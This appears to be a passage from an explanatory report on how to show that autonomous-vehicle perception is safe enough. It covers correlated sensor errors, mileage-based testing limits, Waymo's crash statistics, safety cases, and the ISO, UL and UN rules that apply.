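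Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also suggest that how long an error lasts matters more than the share of frames it affects. When a car followed another vehicle, detecting the vehicle ahead in more frames reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

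In an example from Salvi and colleagues, a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the vehicle in 1% of frames and the errors are independent, 14 misses in a row are practically impossible. But if each miss has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, the probability of missing the vehicle in all of 14 given consecutive frames is about 0.25%.

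*The missing link* uses a separate formula for each set of conditions to estimate the risk of dangerous sequences from errors in single frames. In its example, a car repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, calculates its speed incorrectly and turns left in front of it. Rain or snow can cause a series of these errors, so a formula that works in dry weather may greatly underestimate the risk in wet or snowy weather. Engineers need continuous recordings rather than unrelated images to measure how long errors last.

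### When a second sensor or monitor helps less than expected

If two sensors or networks are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each is wrong with probability *p* = 1% and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases. With the correlation of 0.60 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured, both are wrong in 0.60% of cases, 60 times as many.

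Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated how much independent subsystems could reduce the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that a whole system meets a target of one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres, a developer would need about 15 billion kilometres without a fatal accident. If the system has two independent subsystems, either of which can prevent the accident, each must fail no more than about once in 70,000 kilometres. Testing each over some 260,000 kilometres would be enough.

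A tiny correlation removes most of this saving. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.001 would raise the distance for each subsystem to about 18 million kilometres. At a correlation of 0.60, there would be no saving. The developer would also need data to prove that the correlation is low.

Sensors that work in different ways can still fail for the same reason. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that the algorithms for radar and lidar both sometimes have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background. It concludes that using different types of sensor can reduce the effect of shared causes but not eliminate it. Possenti and colleagues add software faults that freeze or delay images before the system combines them.

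Shared errors can also make a system too confident. Several common rules for combining sources, listed by Cheng and colleagues, assume that the evidence is independent. Suppose two networks each provide evidence that makes a pole 10 times as likely as a pedestrian. If the evidence is independent, the two results together make a pole 100 times as likely as a pedestrian. If the same shadow misled both networks, the second result adds no new evidence, but the rules still give a ratio of 100.

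The same caution applies to runtime monitors. If a monitor catches 90% of the classifier's errors in clear weather, 80% in rain and 20% in fog, then with the original mix of weather, about 0.11% of all objects have a wrong label that the monitor accepts. A developer who tested the monitor only in clear weather and assumed that it always catches 90% of errors would calculate 0.028%, about a quarter of the true figure.

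### From perception errors to collisions

*MTBF Model for AVs*, by Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) of Intel and Mobileye, calculates the mean time between failures (MTBF) from perception errors that could cause a collision. One type of error makes the situation look safer than it is, for example by missing a stationary car, while the other makes it look more dangerous and can cause unnecessary braking. The model multiplies the rate of each type by the probability that the car is in a situation where that error would cause a collision. It then adds up the results for different roads and speeds, and the MTBF is the inverse of the total.

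If a car makes one serious perception error in 100,000 hours and spends 10% of its time in situations where that error would cause a collision, it would have one such collision in a million hours. Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers average one severe accident in 100,000 hours, so they consider one in a million hours a suitable minimum target. Using recordings of German motorway traffic, they found that a car following its lane would need a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ to meet that target.

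The calculation counts only errors that change the car's decision about emergency braking, so this limit can't be compared with an error rate for all frames. It also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Fog can make both more likely, so engineers would need to calculate the risk in fog separately instead of multiplying averages for all weather.

The model leaves out planning errors because it assumes that formal rules for safe distances prevent them. By contrast, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that failures of the driving policy, which decides how the car should respond, had much more influence on accidents than perception failures. That result depends partly on the paper's assumptions that perception failures are rare and, in the study that combined both kinds of failure, that detecting a hazard late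 cannot cause an accident. A classifier that mislabels a pedestrian for half a second detects the hazard late, so the paper's model may understate the danger from classifiers.

### How many miles would be enough?

Counting crashes avoids these assumptions, but serious crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If the probability of a failure in each mile is *F*, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *F*:

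n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Cars would therefore need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no worse. The distances are longer if failures occur, or if the goal is to show an improvement:

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
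| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the required distance would be 215 billion miles.

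Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot show before release that autonomous vehicles are safe in terms of deaths and injuries. The benchmark of human driving also changes over time. The US traffic death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, more than 50% higher than in 2013.

Testing perception directly would be even less practical, because people would have to label the images. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that proving a low enough rate of fatal perception failures would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. At German wages, labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

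### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of injuries. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
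| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures for Waymo come from crash reports that NHTSA requires. For human drivers, Waymo uses police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Both sets of figures include crashes regardless of fault.

Police records omit some injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, that rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The other two human rates have no such correction.

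The size of the reduction depends on the human benchmark as well as on Waymo's driving. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, but the benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a system can beat it without being safer than an attentive driver in a new car. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addresses this. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. However, the insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo.

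The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made a more independent check. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers reviewed 736 crash reports from several companies and judged 22% of the crashes serious enough for a police report. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles of driverless operation, or about 1.3 per million miles. IIHS classified the crashes itself, but the reports and mileage came from companies. It could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors without their mileage, which was not available.

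*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which does not require mileage data. Its results fit Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell especially sharply. But comparing crash types cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

Deaths are still too rare to draw a conclusion from, and Waymo does not report them separately. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a 5% chance of causing none over that distance.

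#### What the rates say about the classifier

The reduction in injury crashes reflects the whole service, including its sensors, planning, speed limits and remote staff, so a worse classifier could go unnoticed if planning improved. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes over the period. If classification errors caused nine of them and that number doubled, the reduction would only fall from 82% to 81%.

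The figures also combine many software versions. Waymo's cars drove roughly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so they averaged two or three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled the rate, its first week would have about five on average. But even at the old rate, about one week in eight would have five or more, so the company could not reliably detect the change that quickly from injury crashes alone.

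Waymo's results do not carry over to other companies, whose cars have different sensors, software and operational design domains. They apply even less to driver assistance, where a person corrects some of the errors. They may not apply to Waymo's own cars in new conditions either. The comparison covers only surface streets, and it is not evidence of safety on freeways or in snow.

### When is the risk acceptable?

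A German government ethics commission, which both Oboril and colleagues and Gottschalk and colleagues cite, argued that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. This is a reasonable minimum, but overall harm can fall while the risk to one group rises. For example, a system that reduced total deaths from ten to six but raised pedestrian deaths from two to three would meet this standard.

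Some argue for releasing self-driving cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that this could prevent more harm than waiting for a much better system. The argument is strong if the cars are safer, but the mileage calculations show that a developer may be unable to prove a small improvement statistically before release.

Developers therefore use a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says it uses its safety case and release criteria to decide whether software is "safe enough", and crash statistics as a check after release. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) makes the sum over cells part of a safety case for the whole system.

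For our pedestrian at the kerb, the main claim might be that a wrong label very rarely causes the car to hit someone. Engineers could support it with the error rate in each condition, measurements of how long errors last, tests of the monitor and proof that the car can brake in time. A reviewer should also look for assumptions that connect these results, such as that the classifier and its monitor fail independently. If fog impairs both, good results from separate tests do not establish the main claim.

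### What the voluntary standards require

Four standards are especially relevant to learned perception. None of them sets a single maximum error rate for classifiers.

| Standard | Edition | Main subject | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Hazards from faulty electronics and software | Monitoring for safety problems in the field |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards when the system works as built but not well enough | Watching for new dangerous conditions |
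| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Checking AI components in operation and managing updates |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Measuring whether the safety case still holds |

ISO 26262 grades hazards by their severity, how often people are exposed to them and how well a driver can control them. For the strictest grade, it gives a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. The target is relevant to a bit flip in the classifier's memory, but it does not cover errors by an undamaged network, such as mislabelling a pedestrian in fog.

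ISO 21448, which covers the pedestrian case, requires developers to look for conditions that trigger errors, define an acceptable level of risk and provide evidence that dangerous situations, including ones they have not yet identified, are rare enough. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a complete operational design domain because images have so many dimensions. Some unknown dangers will therefore remain at release, so monitoring in the field is essential.

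ISO/PAS 8800 applies these ideas to AI. It covers safety requirements for an AI component, the choice and quality of its data, testing, and the argument that the component is safe. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, before there is enough agreement for a full international standard.

UL 4600 requires a safety case and uses *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can show when an assumption in the safety case is wrong. In the weather example, the developer assumed that 1% of objects would appear in fog. If measurements from cars on the road show 5%, the estimated error rate rises from 0.28% to 0.68%, and the developer has to review the safety case even if there has been no crash. Measuring the share of objects in fog doesn't require labelled images. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile while the system is running and using a separate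 method to detect sudden changes.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are binding only where a law, an approval authority or a contract requires them, although Oboril and colleagues write that manufacturers must meet both to receive certification. Even where the standards are not binding, a manufacturer that ignores them may find it harder to defend its decisions after a crash.

### The UN rules on automated driving

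On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two regulations for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems do not pose an unreasonable risk. According to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), one of the two is a UN Regulation, which countries can use to approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation for countries that use different approval systems, including the United States.

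The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life, according to UN News (2026). Their virtual tests must meet credibility criteria, which matters for perception because a network may react differently to simulated and real images. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed Global Technical Regulation, also lists track and real-road tests, a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitoring and reporting after release.

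The co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said at a meeting in March that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the report). They do not rely on one crash rate or classifier score. This approach suits neural networks, since a manufacturer could train a classifier to pass a fixed set of images. But it makes safety depend heavily on how well authorities can judge a manufacturer's argument. The motoring federation FIA called the regulations a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

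Adoption does not make the rules binding everywhere. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* said that the UN Regulation would enter into force in about a month, but countries normally have six months to object. Early 2027 is therefore more likely, and the regulation was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. The Global Technical Regulation does not bind manufacturers directly, since each country has to put it into its own law.

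In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve new models before sale. NHTSA can seek recalls, and its order to report crashes is legally binding, unlike the four voluntary standards. States can add their own requirements, such as California's permits for driverless cars.
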